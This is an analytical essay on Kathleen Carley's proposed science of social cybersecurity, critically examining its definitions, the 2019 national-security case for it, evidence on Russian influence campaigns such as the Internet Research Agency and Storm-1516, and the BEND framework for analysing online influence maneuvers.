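# Kathleen Carley's founding statements of social cybersecurity as a science

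## What Carley means by social cybersecurity

Social cybersecurity is Kathleen Carley's name for the study of how people and groups are vulnerable to manipulation online, and for the work of building defences against it. Carley, a computational social scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and her co-authors set it out between 2018 and 2020 as a new science, separate from the cybersecurity that protects computers. She trained as a sociologist, joined Carnegie Mellon in 1984 and is best known for dynamic network analysis, which tracks how large networks of ties between people, ideas and resources change over time. Her biography in NSI's *Social Cyber-Security Dynamics* (2019) lists her as chief executive of Netanomics, which supplies the network-analysis program ORA-PRO.

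Four texts set out the proposal. The earliest, *Social Cyber-Security* (2018), is a six-page paper that Carley wrote with Guido Cervone, Nitin Agarwal and Huan Liu for fellow modellers of social behaviour, who met in Washington in July 2018 at a conference that Carley chaired, according to her curriculum vitae (Carley, 2025). In the spring of 2019, she and Lt. Col. David Beskow, an Army officer taking a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, published *Social Cybersecurity* (2019) in the Army journal *Military Review* to make a national security case to the Department of Defense. The same year, a committee on which Carley sat gave the subject a chapter in the National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019), a research agenda for US intelligence analysis. Carley wrote *Social cybersecurity* (2020) for a wider public, and named policy makers, scholars and corporations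 as possible users of the findings.

### Bots, cyborgs, trolls and communities

Several terms recur in these texts. Something is "cyber-mediated" if it takes place through computer networks or if those networks shape it. A bot is a social media account that uses software to post, repost, follow and like. In *Future Force* (2020), the Office of Naval Research's science magazine, Beskow and Carley note that a programmer can automate most of this with a few lines of code, and that some bots are useful, such as those that warn of natural disasters. In a cyborg account, a person handles the delicate conversations while software handles the high-volume activity. A troll is a person who posts to disrupt or provoke. The word comes from users of Usenet, an early system of internet forums, who compared a baited question to a fishing line dragged through the water.

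Carley's basic unit of study is the topic-oriented community, a set of accounts "more or less talking to each other about more or less the same thing." Members are connected both by following, mentioning or reposting each other and by posting about a shared subject. One of Carley's examples is people discussing the Army-Navy game. The ties can be loose, as among plane spotters, who form a vast community with few connections. Carley calls a community an echo chamber when its ties are extremely dense and its topic is very narrow, and she regards this as a pathological form of topic-oriented community. An account can belong to many communities at once, and members can be bots or people.

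### The definition

The 2018 paper's one-sentence definition of social cybersecurity covers two quite different tasks. The first is to "characterize, understand, and forecast" cyber-mediated changes in human behaviour and in social, cultural and political outcomes. The second is to "build the cyber-infrastructure needed for society to persist in its essential character" under changing conditions and in the face of actual or imminent "social cyber-threats". In *Social Cyber-Security Dynamics*, the slides for a June 2019 talk, Carley (2019) labels the first "the science" and the second "the engineering".

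The scientific part is ambitious but ordinary. Characterising a change means describing and measuring it, and understanding it means explaining it. Forecasts can turn out wrong, so anyone can check how well the researchers are doing. The difficulty is that the wording also covers cyber-mediated changes in human behaviour produced by online shopping and internet dating. Only the example that follows in the paper narrows the scope to technology and theory for assessing, predicting and mitigating attempts by bots, cyborgs or people to manipulate communities by altering or controlling the information environment.

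The other part of the definition involves more than engineering, because someone must make a political judgement about which features of a society matter before an engineer can build something to preserve them. The paper does not explain what a society's "essential character" consists of or who gets to decide. The verb "persist" also doesn't distinguish between change that outsiders impose by deceit and change that members of the society want. Many of the Arab Spring protesters, who made heavy use of social media, wanted to alter the essential character of their societies, so the definition, read literally, would put the engineers on the side of the governments.

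Carley surely does not intend that. In *Future Force* she and Beskow write of a *democratic* society that keeps its "core values", and they hope that the nation will continue "unchanged in their essential forms with democratic institutions." Restricting the concern to democratic societies deals with the Arab Spring but not with quarrels inside a democracy, which are often about the core values themselves. Carley's own wording also shifts. In the Navy magazine she describes bots, trolls and memes as tools for "undermining the status quo", which plenty of legitimate politics also aims to do. In a nearly identical sentence in the journal article of the same year, they are tools for "undermining civil society".

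"Undue influence" raises a similar problem. The 2018 paper aims to stop actors from compromising the online environment so as to "unduly influence or manipulate" people, and Carley asks in 2020 how social discourse can persist without such influence. Neither text gives a test for when influence is undue. Influence alone can't be the test, since the field borrows from marketing and offers its methods back to marketers. Falsehood doesn't work either, because Carley observes that many disinformation campaigns rely on innuendo or on facts out of context, and that stories labelled disinformation are often just alternative interpretations. Automation fails as a test because some bots issue disaster warnings. Concealment of who is really speaking looks more promising, but Carley does not adopt it.

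Carnegie Mellon University's *About Our Research*, which describes the centre that Carley has directed since 2019, still lists among its goals finding "principles and guidelines for separating acceptable from unacceptable manipulation." The founding definition therefore relies on a distinction that its proponents have not yet worked out.

On the question of who would draw the line, Carley makes governance one of seven research areas and asks for many perspectives on law, rights and education. Goolsby, a programme officer at the Office of Naval Research, wants legal and ethical experts to weigh the effects on free speech and freedom of association. In the meantime, the decision lay with social media companies. The National Academies committee compared the national bodies that support each field and found that cybersecurity had the government's computer emergency team, while social cybersecurity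 had "nothing comparable", only social media companies managing themselves.

The 2018 paper explicitly values a free and open information environment, which is more informative than "essential character". In this environment, people exchange ideas freely and know the source of what they read, false material is identifiable and scarce, and nobody uses technology to distort public opinion. These aims can conflict. Somebody has to keep false material scarce, and each removal limits free exchange a little. Identifying sources protects against bots but endangers dissidents. Goolsby, for example, says that anonymity lets people communicate in relative safety but also enables crime and abuse. The paper doesn't rank the aims, so it offers little guidance when they conflict.

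### Where the field stops

Carley distinguishes social cybersecurity, which concerns how attackers compromise people, from cybersecurity, which concerns how they compromise machines and databases. The National Academies committee illustrates the difference with malware hidden in kitten pictures on Twitter. A cybersecurity researcher studies how the attacker embeds the malware and how to detect it, while a social cybersecurity researcher studies how bots get people to share the pictures and which groups are likely to download them.

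Phishing is the use of a fraudulent message to extract passwords or other sensitive information. According to the 2018 paper, it belongs to both cybersecurity and social cybersecurity, and the purpose of the inquiry determines which field a case falls under. Someone concerned with privacy wants to keep an individual's data from the thief, while a social cybersecurity researcher studies phishing as part of a campaign to influence a group. Theft and influence can be stages of a single attack. In 2013 the Syrian Electronic Army broke into the Associated Press's Twitter account, which is a matter for cybersecurity, and used it to falsely report an explosion at the White House. Stock prices fell because people trusted the source.

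Carley and her co-authors set individual privacy aside. When Carley mapped the field's literature in 2020, she left out papers on privacy because she considered it a field in its own right. That is a reasonable division of labour, but privacy still bears on the method of social cybersecurity. Researchers who look for manipulation collect the posts and contacts of large numbers of people, most of whom have manipulated nobody, and the 2018 paper lists "privacy versus detection" among its unsettled policy problems.

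Carley's weakest distinction is between social cybersecurity and cognitive security, which she defines as the study of how to craft messages that exploit the normal limits of human thinking. An example would be a headline that plays on confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's existing beliefs. Social cybersecurity, by contrast, deals with people "situated in society", and so with things like bots that form groups by introducing strangers to one another. But in the same article she says that influence campaigns exploit confirmation bias and the fight-or-flight reflex, so social cybersecurity needs the psychology too.

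Others divide the field differently. In his foreword to *Future Force*, Rear Adm. Charles Brown, then the Navy's chief of information, treats "social-cyber" as one line of attack within a larger "cognitive domain". In the Information Professionals Association's *A Center for Cognitive Security*, a former programme manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposes building a cognitive security centre on the results of a $50 million social media research programme. The difference is probably one of emphasis, with cognitive approaches focusing on the individual mind and social cybersecurity on the network around it.

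### Three ways to study false news

The 2018 paper illustrates what the new field would do that existing ones do not by comparing three hypothetical teams studying false news on Twitter. The National Academies chapter makes the same comparison at greater length.

The computer scientists start with tweets, typically 2,000 to 10,000, that people have labelled as containing false news or not. They train an algorithm on half of the tweets and test it on the other half. Then they compare its precision (the share of the tweets it flags that are false) and its recall (the share of the false tweets that it flags) with those of older algorithms. Their goal is prediction, and the resulting algorithm works poorly outside the setting that supplied the training data.

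The social scientists take a set of tweets from a particular context, use other sources to establish which are false, and test whether the false tweets differ from the others in number, topic, sender or how often people repost them. Their goal is explanation, and they use these comparisons to test a theory, such as one about how rumours spread. But they leave out the role of the technology, and their explanation may hold only in that context.

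The social cybersecurity team asks how the technology affects who receives which message and who talks to whom. It combines network analysis, statistics and text mining to profile messages with and without false news, users who do and don't send it, and users who are and aren't receptive to it. It tries new methods on both old and new data, and develops theory and method together. Carley and her co-authors want the results to both explain and predict "in the wild", and they judge them by "operational utility", meaning their usefulness to someone who has to act.

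Including the receptive users is a gain, since neither of the other imagined teams asks who is susceptible. Otherwise the comparison is too favourable to social cybersecurity. It presents the two established disciplines in their narrowest form, though Liu himself had just co-written a paper for a data-mining conference that characterised messages by how they propagate. The third team also faces the labelling problem, because it cannot profile messages that contain false news until somebody has decided which ones do. The 2018 paper sets out a research programme and has no worked study in which the combined approach beats the other two on the same tweets.

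### An older use of the name

Another group at Carnegie Mellon was already using the term "social cybersecurity" for something else. Sauvik Das, then a doctoral student there, studied with the computer scientists Jason Hong and Laura Dabbish why people neglect security tools such as two-factor authentication, and whether their friends' example might change that. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Psyber Security*, Hong got the idea at his start-up when he overheard a woman learn that an acquaintance had slipped on the ice, dropped his laptop and lost access to his files. She immediately backed up her own data.

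In their best-known experiment, the team showed each of 50,000 Facebook users one of eight announcements about optional security features. Seven mentioned that the user's friends already had the features switched on, and the eighth did not. The version with the exact number of friends led 37% more viewers to explore the features than the plain announcement did, but adoption rates did not differ between people who saw a social prompt and those who saw the plain one.

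This work treats social influence as a remedy for ordinary hacking, whereas Carley treats it as the means of attack. The two programmes have little in common except their name and university.

Das used the phrase "social cybersecurity" in the title of a journal article, *Social cybersecurity* (Das, 2016), two years before Carley's conference paper. He also used it as the title of his Carnegie Mellon dissertation, *Social Cybersecurity* (Das, 2017), and presented the work at a security conference in January 2018 in *Social Cybersecurity* (Das, 2018). The reference list of Carley's 2018 paper does not include him. The National Academies chapter calls "social cybersecurity" the recognised term for the study of online manipulation. A footnote mentions that the term can also refer to the threats themselves, but does not mention Das's usage.

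Some readers have since confused the two fields. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Risk of Increase in Social Cyber Security in 2020*, for example, follows the *Military Review* article's account of people "hacking" other people with a paper by Das, as if both belonged to the same field.

The idea behind Carley's use of "social cybersecurity" has an older source. Goolsby (2012) used the term "social cyber-attack" in *Letter on Security in Crowdsourcing* on 6 September 2012, after ethnic violence in the Indian state of Assam. She developed it the following year in a policy memo, *On Cybersecurity, Crowdsourcing, and Social Cyber-Attack*. According to the memo, people in Indian cities received texts and doctored photographs of a riot that was not happening, passed them to friends, and fled in such numbers that they swamped the train stations. Police arrested one man who had allegedly sent more than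 20,000 messages.

Goolsby distinguished premeditated attacks, which create alarm in a social network, from opportunistic ones, which exploit existing alarm, and thought Assam was both. Her memo already contains most of what Carley later put under social cybersecurity: false messages, trusted contacts who relay them, automated accounts that inflate the numbers, and a crowd as the target. Liu and his students at Arizona State University did the data mining for the memo, and Agarwal published a study of propaganda botnets with Goolsby in 2017. Both men co-authored Carley's paper in 2018.

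## The 2019 case for a national security requirement

Beskow and Carley wrote their *Military Review* article for officers, and its subtitle calls social cybersecurity "an emerging national security requirement." They don't set out the argument step by step, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Information now reaches people through many loosely controlled channels, where a few governments and news organisations used to control most of it.
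2. Someone who wants to influence a society no longer has to be in it or near it.
3. Societies that value free speech are therefore more exposed than closed ones.
4. The bonds that hold a society together are its true "center of gravity", the military term for the source of strength that an enemy most needs to attack.
5. Russia is already attacking those bonds.
6. Military leaders must therefore understand social cybersecurity and help with the defence.

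### The evidence for each step

Beskow and Carley describe how information has decentralised. Large outlets once gave everybody much the same news, whereas social networks give each person a different selection and leave the fact-checking to readers who grew up trusting what they read. Platforms also have less financial incentive to be accurate, since they earn their money from traffic, while a newspaper that is consistently wrong loses customers. Beskow and Carley say that "most of the world" gets its information this way, citing a 2017 Pew Research Center survey. The survey covered only Americans, but the direction of change is clear enough.

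Producing propaganda has also become easier since 2019. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after its operators adopted generative AI. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the team examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that the operators had doubled their output without making it less persuasive.

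Beskow and Carley argue that influence used to require physical proximity. A person had to be in Rome to influence the conversation in the Roman forum, and even radio and leaflets required some closeness. They overstate this when they add that geography largely confined Soviet propaganda to Eastern Europe and Asia. Two pages earlier they quote Oleg Kalugin, a KGB major general, on "active measures", the covert operations by which the KGB tried to divide and discredit its opponents, and his list of audiences includes Africa and Latin America. In the 1980s the KGB also spread a story around the world that the Pentagon had created the AIDS virus. Influence at a distance predates the internet, but the internet has made it much faster and cheaper, which is enough for their argument.

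The claim that open societies are more vulnerable rests on a single contrast with North Korea, "arguably the most closed nation on earth", which is still largely immune to manipulation through the internet. But hardly any North Koreans can use the internet, so the example shows only that people are safe from messages that can't reach them. It would be more useful to compare democracies with dictatorships that are also online. In that comparison, the paper's own account of the Arab Spring counts against the claim, because movements that organised through social media overthrew several autocratic governments. The paper does give a plausible reason why democracies find it harder to respond. The platforms are private companies that lose customers when they take sides, and the public tends to assume that government censorship is partisan.

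Jayamaha and Matisek (2018) had made a similar argument a few months earlier in *Social Media Warriors*, published in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. They also think that hostile states exploit the legal protections of open societies, but they put more weight on existing divisions. They expect a divisive campaign to have less effect in homogeneous Iceland than in a country with deep ethnic or religious divisions. Iceland is as free and connected as anywhere, so if they are right, openness alone doesn't determine how exposed a country is. They offer no measurements either.

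The idea that society is the centre of gravity comes from counterinsurgency, where armies compete with guerrillas for the support of a population. Beskow and Carley quote a 2009 *Small Wars Journal* article that urged the US military to shift its attention from the physical to the human side of war. They concede that nobody yet knows how this shift would change large-scale combat, and that geography still matters, as when Russia annexed Crimea largely for its port. A few paragraphs later, however, they call the fabric of society "the true center of gravity of a nation" without qualification. They also assert that a fractured nation is less able to withstand an attack. That may well be true, but they cite no case in which an enemy took advantage of a nation fractured by online manipulation.

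The section on Russia has the most evidence, mostly quotations. Gen. Philip Breedlove, then NATO's supreme commander in Europe, described Russia's information warfare as a "blitzkrieg" in 2014. Dmitry Kiselev, a Russian state media chief, called information wars the main type of war. The best-known source is a 2013 article by Gen. Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff. Beskow and Carley read it as his reflections on the Arab Spring and on American operations in Yugoslavia, Iraq and Afghanistan, whereas Western readers took it for a blueprint for "hybrid" war, which mixes military force with other means. In Gerasimov's view, information operations had achieved much in the Middle East before any troops arrived. Beskow and Carley's reading makes the article weaker evidence of a Russian master plan, though Gerasimov did want Russia to speed up its own information warfare.

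Beskow and Carley also point out that the Russian Academy of Sciences has developed mathematical models of rumours since at least 2003. The Russian researchers present this work as defensive, but Beskow and Carley assume that it has offensive uses. A Russian officer could make the same assumption about Carley's models, which the US Navy helps to fund.

Beskow and Carley describe few concrete operations. They write, without citing a source, that manipulators in Ukraine built online communities of young men around accounts that shared adult content, then fed them anti-Ukrainian and pro-Russian messages. They give more detail about USAReally, a website that Alexander Malkevich set up in Moscow before the 2018 US midterm elections. Malkevich wanted American news outlets, or at least news aggregators, to pick up its divisive stories. They don't report whether any did, or how many people visited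 the site. Their only original data is a diagram of Twitter accounts that discussed a Swedish election, marked by whether each account behaved like a bot. These examples are reasonable evidence that Russian officials wanted to divide Western societies and that some people were trying to do so. They don't show how far those efforts succeeded, and the argument that the threat is a military one depends on their having had some success.

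### What the authors ask for

Beskow and Carley's recommendations are milder than their rhetoric. They want the military to educate its members directly, and the public indirectly, about how information now spreads and how to check it. They want researchers from many disciplines to work on the problem. They also ask the Department of Defense to find its role in an effort shared with other agencies. The only part of that role they specify is promoting American values, through everything from online interaction to a platoon leader's handshake.

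Their most specific request concerns application programming interfaces, or APIs, which let programs read from a platform or post to it automatically. People who build bots and people who hunt them both depend on APIs, which the authors call the access point for "both offensive and defensive social cyber operations". Military rules severely restricted access for some units and were unclear for others. The authors want more flexible rules that still protect "the privacy of well-intentioned individuals". But an analyst usually has to look at someone's posts to judge their intentions, so the person loses their privacy before the analyst knows whether it should be protected. And because attack and defence use the same access, a rule that allows it for one also allows it for the other unless someone limits what units may do with it.

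The authors also warn against laws that governments were considering, which would make platforms let users flag false content. If bots could flag content too, they could mark accurate reports as fake "at the speed of algorithms", and the authors think this would do far more damage than the original falsehoods. They cite no case of this happening. The damage would depend mainly on how a platform handles flags. Automatic removal would let bots take down accurate reports, whereas human review would leave the platform with a backlog of false flags. Still, the point is a good one, and this is one of the few places where the authors consider that attackers will study a defence.

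Beskow and Carley want to remove any "wedge of distrust" that outsiders have artificially driven between the military and the public. But some distrust comes from the military's own conduct. In *Information as power*, a study of US military information policy, Mueller and Grindal recount how commanders in Afghanistan in 2010 ordered an Army information unit to profile visiting US senators and help persuade them to provide more troops and money. One of the unit's officers objected that this was illegal, and the newspapers reported it.

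The Pentagon's own online work raises a related difficulty. According to Lawfare, US Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Central Asia, sponsored news sites such as Al-Mashareq and Caravanserai. It usually acknowledged this on the sites' "About" pages but not in the social media posts through which most readers found the articles. Covert personas shared links to some of the sites until the platforms removed the accounts. Carley and her co-authors described in 2018 an open information environment in which people know the source of what they read, and a Defense Department role of this kind would work against that.

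### Testing the blitzkrieg claim

Beskow and Carley's boldest claim, made in the introduction, is that the information blitzkrieg, if left unchecked, will have "strategic effects on par with the physical blitzkrieg" at the start of the Second World War, which knocked France out of the war in six weeks. They don't describe what an equivalent effect would be in a country that hasn't been invaded. Their prediction is also hard to refute, because if no catastrophe happens, anyone can credit the defences.

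The 2016 US election is about as close as researchers will get to an unchecked case. The Internet Research Agency, which was closely linked to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans, and Twitter removed many of them only later. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in several waves between April and October 2016, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers also collected all the posts from the accounts these users followed, 1.2 billion in total, and used Twitter's list of Russian accounts to find which Russian posts could have appeared in each person's feed.

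The team roughly estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from the Russian accounts. But exposure was concentrated, with 1% of the respondents accounting for 70% of it and 10% for nearly all of it. In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans got about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the Russian campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

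Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more exposure had changed more over the campaign. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and respondents' positions on eight policy issues, their ideology, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or their votes. A small study can miss a real effect, so the team also tested how large an effect their data could rule out. For 17 of the 18 measures of attitudes and perceived polarisation, they could rule out effects larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered small. In 95% of their simulations, exposure added less than 0.7 percentage points to Trump's vote. The only state he won by a smaller margin was Michigan, at about 0.2 points, and winning Michigan alone would not have given Hillary Clinton the election.

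This is strong evidence against the version of the blitzkrieg claim in which foreign posts change what people think and how they vote. It isn't conclusive, because nobody assigned the posts at random, the researchers couldn't tell which posts people saw, and they studied only Twitter. Much of the exposure was among committed Republicans, so the study also provides little evidence about how the same posts would have affected undecided voters.

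Beskow and Carley could reply that votes are the wrong thing to measure, since they write that some operations aim only to increase agitation and reduce trust, whichever story wins. The finding on perceived polarisation is some evidence against this reply too, but seeing the candidates as far apart isn't the same as distrusting elections, and Eady and colleagues didn't measure distrust. They suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, in which case talk of a blitzkrieg adds to that effect.

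Anyone who makes this reply still has to show that a campaign lowered trust. Jayamaha and Matisek infer that the adversaries' strategy "seems to be effective" from Americans' near-record-low trust in government. But the Pew figures they cite go back to 1958, and most of the decline came before social media existed.

A newer study from Clemson University, *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026), tests a claim between the two, that a campaign can change what people talk about. It examines Storm-1516, a Russian-aligned operation that plants invented stories and pays influencers to spread them until ordinary users repeat them. The study uses eleven stories from July 2023 to December 2024 about luxuries that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had supposedly bought, including yachts, a Bugatti and a vineyard in France.

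The stories suit this kind of study because almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Bugattis together before. For each story, the researchers compared the four weeks before its release with the release week and the following four weeks. They measured the share of posts about the couple on X (formerly Twitter) that contained the story's keywords, and the equivalent share of Google searches. They also used a language model to classify 40,000 posts to see whether talk of corruption in general had risen. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

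| Measure | Release week | One week later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X with the story's keywords | +7.6 | +0.9 | +1.6* |
| Posts on X implying corruption | +6.8 | −0.6* | −0.6* |
| Google searches with the keywords | +5.3 | +2.5 | +0.8 |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from no change.

The corruption figure is the most informative of these. Posts implying corruption rose from about 10% of the conversation to 17%, so the stories added to the total rather than only displacing older rumours. Keyword counts are less informative because people who mock or debunk a story also use its keywords. Fact-checkers responded to nearly every story, often quickly, but posts supporting the corruption theme still outnumbered posts debunking it by more than 27 to one.

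The effect was brief, and averaged over all 78 weeks it comes to about one extra post in a hundred. Warren and colleagues calculate that the operation may have accounted for 7 to 10% of the conversation on its chosen topics throughout the period, but only if its other stories did as well as these eleven. The language model missed 42% of the corruption posts that human coders found in a test sample. The study also had no comparison group, so other news in a release week could have contributed to the effect, although that is unlikely to have happened eleven times.

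In an interview in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Darren Linvill, one of the researchers, argues that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, because politicians may mistake the conversation for public opinion. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, linked to one of the stories, about a yacht, as a reason not to fund Ukraine. But she may have opposed the funding anyway, and nobody has measured whether the stories changed a vote in Congress.

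The study also shows that parts of the 2019 article are out of date. Beskow and Carley call bots "force multipliers", but Viginum, a French government unit that traced 77 Storm-1516 stories, found no widespread use of bot networks to promote them. Influencers did most of the promotion. Data was also cheaper and simpler to get when X was still Twitter, according to Dean Jackson, who conducted the interview. The Clemson team worked mainly from post counts supplied by a commercial monitoring service.

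A foreign campaign can take up a noticeable share of a conversation for a week or so, and can do it repeatedly. That is worth defending against, particularly for a country that depends on foreign aid, but it is far less serious than the fall of France. The operation has continued, and DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes an attempt to undermine international trust in the ability of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to defend themselves and support Ukraine. This is close to what Kalugin described, sowing discord among allies, and here too the effect on trust still needs to be measured.

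### Reception among military and security readers

A course called "Cybersecurity & Society" asks students to read the article and summarise their response. Dellolio's answer, *Week 11 Journal Entry 10*, repeats the distinction between hacking machines and hacking people, and calls social cybersecurity an essential part of national security. The article suits such a course because it is short, free and easy to follow, but students who read it alone will see the blitzkrieg comparison without the later evidence.

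In *Social Cybersecurity: A Policy Framework for Addressing Computational Propaganda*, published in the *Journal of Information Warfare*, Phillip Arceneaux and Moriah Harman adopt the term for a policy proposal. They want rapid alert networks, "counterdisinformation command centers", codes of online behaviour and training in media literacy. This goes well beyond the 2019 article, which doesn't propose any such centres. Arceneaux and Harman also treat confirmation bias and hostility between political camps as central to the problem, so they don't keep Carley's distinction between social cybersecurity and cognitive security.

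US military doctrine was moving in the same direction before Beskow and Carley published. Mueller and Grindal trace the change to the shock of the 2016 election. In July 2017 the Pentagon made information a "joint function", giving it the same standing as intelligence and firepower in planning operations. A year later the Joint Chiefs of Staff published a concept for combining physical and informational power. The defence authorisation act for 2020 then affirmed that the secretary of defense may conduct military operations in the information environment, including clandestine ones, to defend the United States, its allies and its interests. The article was part of this shift, but it could not have caused the first two changes because they preceded it.

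Mueller and Grindal criticize the shift as "securitization", in which people with enough authority present a political issue as an existential threat and so make room for measures the public would not otherwise accept. This criticism applies to the article too, since its comparison with 1940 does this. Mueller and Grindal also ask when an exchange of information becomes an act of war that calls for a military response instead of a civilian one. Beskow and Carley do not address this question when they move from the existence of the threat to the duties of officers.

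They also object to grouping influence with cybersecurity. The two can overlap, as when hackers steal emails and a propagandist publishes them, but military services also support one another and nobody proposes merging them. The United States insisted on the difference for years. When Russia and China promoted a code of conduct on "information security" at the United Nations in 2011, American officials contrasted their own technical idea of cybersecurity with the two governments' wish to control content and counter foreign messages. Arceneaux and Harman now fault Western cybersecurity for neglecting the Russian view, in which security covers the manipulation of users as well as networks. Carley wants the wider idea to serve an open society, but the name "social cybersecurity" gives up a distinction that American diplomats had used to defend open societies.

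## How the proposed science analyses an influence campaign

Beskow and Carley also gave their military readers a framework, BEND, for describing what an influence campaign does. It is named after the initials of its sixteen "forms of maneuver", a list that Carley developed in 2020 into a procedure with its own software. A maneuver changes either the narrative (what people in an online community talk about) or the network (who talks to whom).

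| | Narrative | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Engage: bring up a related, relevant topic | Back: make an opinion leader more important, or create one |
| Positive | Explain: give details about the topic | Build: create a group, or the appearance of one |
| Positive | Excite: arouse joy or excitement | Bridge: connect two or more groups |
| Positive | Enhance: encourage the group to stay on the topic | Boost: make a group larger, or make it look larger |
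| Negative | Dismiss: explain why the topic doesn't matter | Neutralize: make an opinion leader less important |
| Negative | Distort: alter the main message | Nuke: break a group up, or make it look broken up |
| Negative | Dismay: arouse sadness or anger | Narrow: cut a group off from other groups |
| Negative | Distract: switch to an irrelevant topic | Neglect: make a group smaller, or make it look smaller |

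A maneuver counts as "positive" whether or not the change it makes is good. For example, a terrorist recruiter who gathers a following and makes it enthusiastic has used two positive maneuvers, Build and Excite.

The four Ds come from Ben Nimmo, an analyst of Russian propaganda, who published them in 2015. Carley thought them too narrow because they cover only messages, and she finds that successful campaigns usually change the community as well. The four Ds are also all ways of causing trouble, but campaigners often please or inform people instead. For example, the bots behind the communities of young men in Ukraine shared provocative pictures and introduced the men to one another before telling them where to get guns and how to join the fighting. During the COVID-19 pandemic, bots spread conspiracy stories from Chinese state media and fake news sites while trolls abused people who disputed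 them. Carley's early evidence suggests that Excite and Enhance may be among the four most common maneuvers for spreading disinformation, along with Dismay and Distort.

The National Academies committee was more cautious in 2019. It thought information maneuvers would fit into four broad strategies much like Nimmo's, and that nobody yet knew whether there were other "strategic purposes to consider". The two positions are compatible if BEND is a list of means. A campaigner can build a community to distort a story inside it, so a longer list of maneuvers doesn't imply a longer list of purposes. The network half of BEND is an improvement either way, since none of the four Ds covers introducing strangers to each other.

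### From posts to maneuvers

An analyst who follows Carley's procedure begins by sorting the accounts into types, such as bots, trolls, news agencies, government bodies and celebrities. A program called BotHunter estimates how likely each account is to be a bot. The analyst also looks for "super-spreaders", who reach unusually many people, and "super-friends", who have many ties that run in both directions.

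Some accounts are hard to classify. Benigni's (2017) doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon, *Detection and Analysis of Online Extremist Communities*, describes applications that posted Islamic blessings every hour from their users' own Twitter accounts. The most popular one he knew of had over 125,000 active users in August 2016. Some of these applications could also repost messages and change whom the user followed, so a person who only wanted the hourly blessings might have let somebody else's campaign use their account.

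The next task is to find the community. ORA-PRO, the network-analysis program, does this by combining the network of who likes or reposts whom with the content of the messages. *Online extremism and the communities that sustain it* (Benigni, Joseph and Carley, 2017), a study of ISIS supporters on Twitter, describes in more detail how such a search can work. The team started with five known propagandists, then collected the 1,345 accounts these five followed and everyone those accounts followed. This produced 119,156 accounts and about 862 million tweets, most of them from people with no visible connection to ISIS.

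To narrow this down, the team used an algorithm that divides a network into groups by maximising a quantity called modularity:

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij}-\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right]\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the tie between accounts $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total strength of account $i$'s ties, and $m$ is the total strength of all ties in the network. The last term is 1 if the two accounts are in the same group and 0 otherwise. Modularity is high when accounts have more ties inside their groups than they would if the same number of ties fell at random.

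When the team grouped accounts by who mentioned whom, all five propagandists were in two groups. Within a few months, 41% of the accounts in one group and 21% in the other had been suspended by Twitter or deleted by their owners. No other group lost more than 5%. The team then trained a classifier to distinguish ISIS supporters from non-supporters, using 5,126 of the suspended or deleted accounts as examples of supporters and 10,000 active accounts as examples of non-supporters. It classified 96% of the labelled accounts correctly, compared with 87% and 84% for two older methods. The final community had over 22,000 members.

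The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because the labels came mostly from Twitter's suspensions and Twitter suspends people for many reasons. Benigni and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expected more than 900 false identifications even if the figure held up. They also counted reposting as endorsement. When they checked again in January 2017, Twitter had suspended 39% of the predicted supporters but only 7% of the predicted non-supporters. That is decent evidence that the method finds communities with many extremists, but much weaker evidence about any particular member.

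Versions of the classifier that ignored hashtags also kept picking up activists for unrelated causes. The team acknowledged that a government could use the method to find dissidents. They had not sought ethics approval, reasoning that they had not tried to connect accounts with offline identities. In *Considering the ethics of big data research*, a commentary published alongside the study, Buchanan (2017) discusses whether the idea of a "data subject" should accompany or replace that of a "human subject" in such research.

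Once the analyst has identified a community, the software scores each message against the sixteen maneuvers. Carley says only that the scores indicate which maneuvers a message is "consistent with". But she defines influence campaigns as maneuvers carried out "with the intent of altering" communities, and a score can't establish intent. The National Academies committee points out that sports teams and terrorist groups recruit and support their followers in the same ways. An analyst who finds many messages consistent with Build and Excite still needs other evidence to tell which kind of group is behind them.

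Finally, the analyst measures how the target's ties and the topics its members discuss have changed over time. Without a comparison, the analyst can't tell whether the campaign caused the change. The committee also found little agreement among researchers about what to measure.

### The Firibi gnome bots

Carley illustrates the method with the "Firibi gnome" bots, a network in a Twitter community of Syrian expatriates and ISIS sympathisers. The bots first mentioned each other in their posts, which made them look like a tight community of their own. Then they followed and reposted a prominent imam, who may have known nothing about it. This brought them to the attention of the imam's many followers, and Twitter began to give their messages priority. The bots then started recommending a website that was collecting money for the children of Syria. According to the National Academies committee,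 some people believed the site was connected to money laundering for ISIS.

In BEND terms, Carley says that the bots used Build when they mentioned each other, "boosted" the imam and "engaged" with the community by reposting him, and used Enhance when they recommended the charity. Only the first label clearly matches her own table, where raising the importance of an opinion leader is Back and Boost means enlarging a group. Engage means bringing up a related topic, which is closer to what the bots did when they introduced the charity. If Carley applies her own categories this loosely in a worked example, two analysts who code the same campaign may well disagree.

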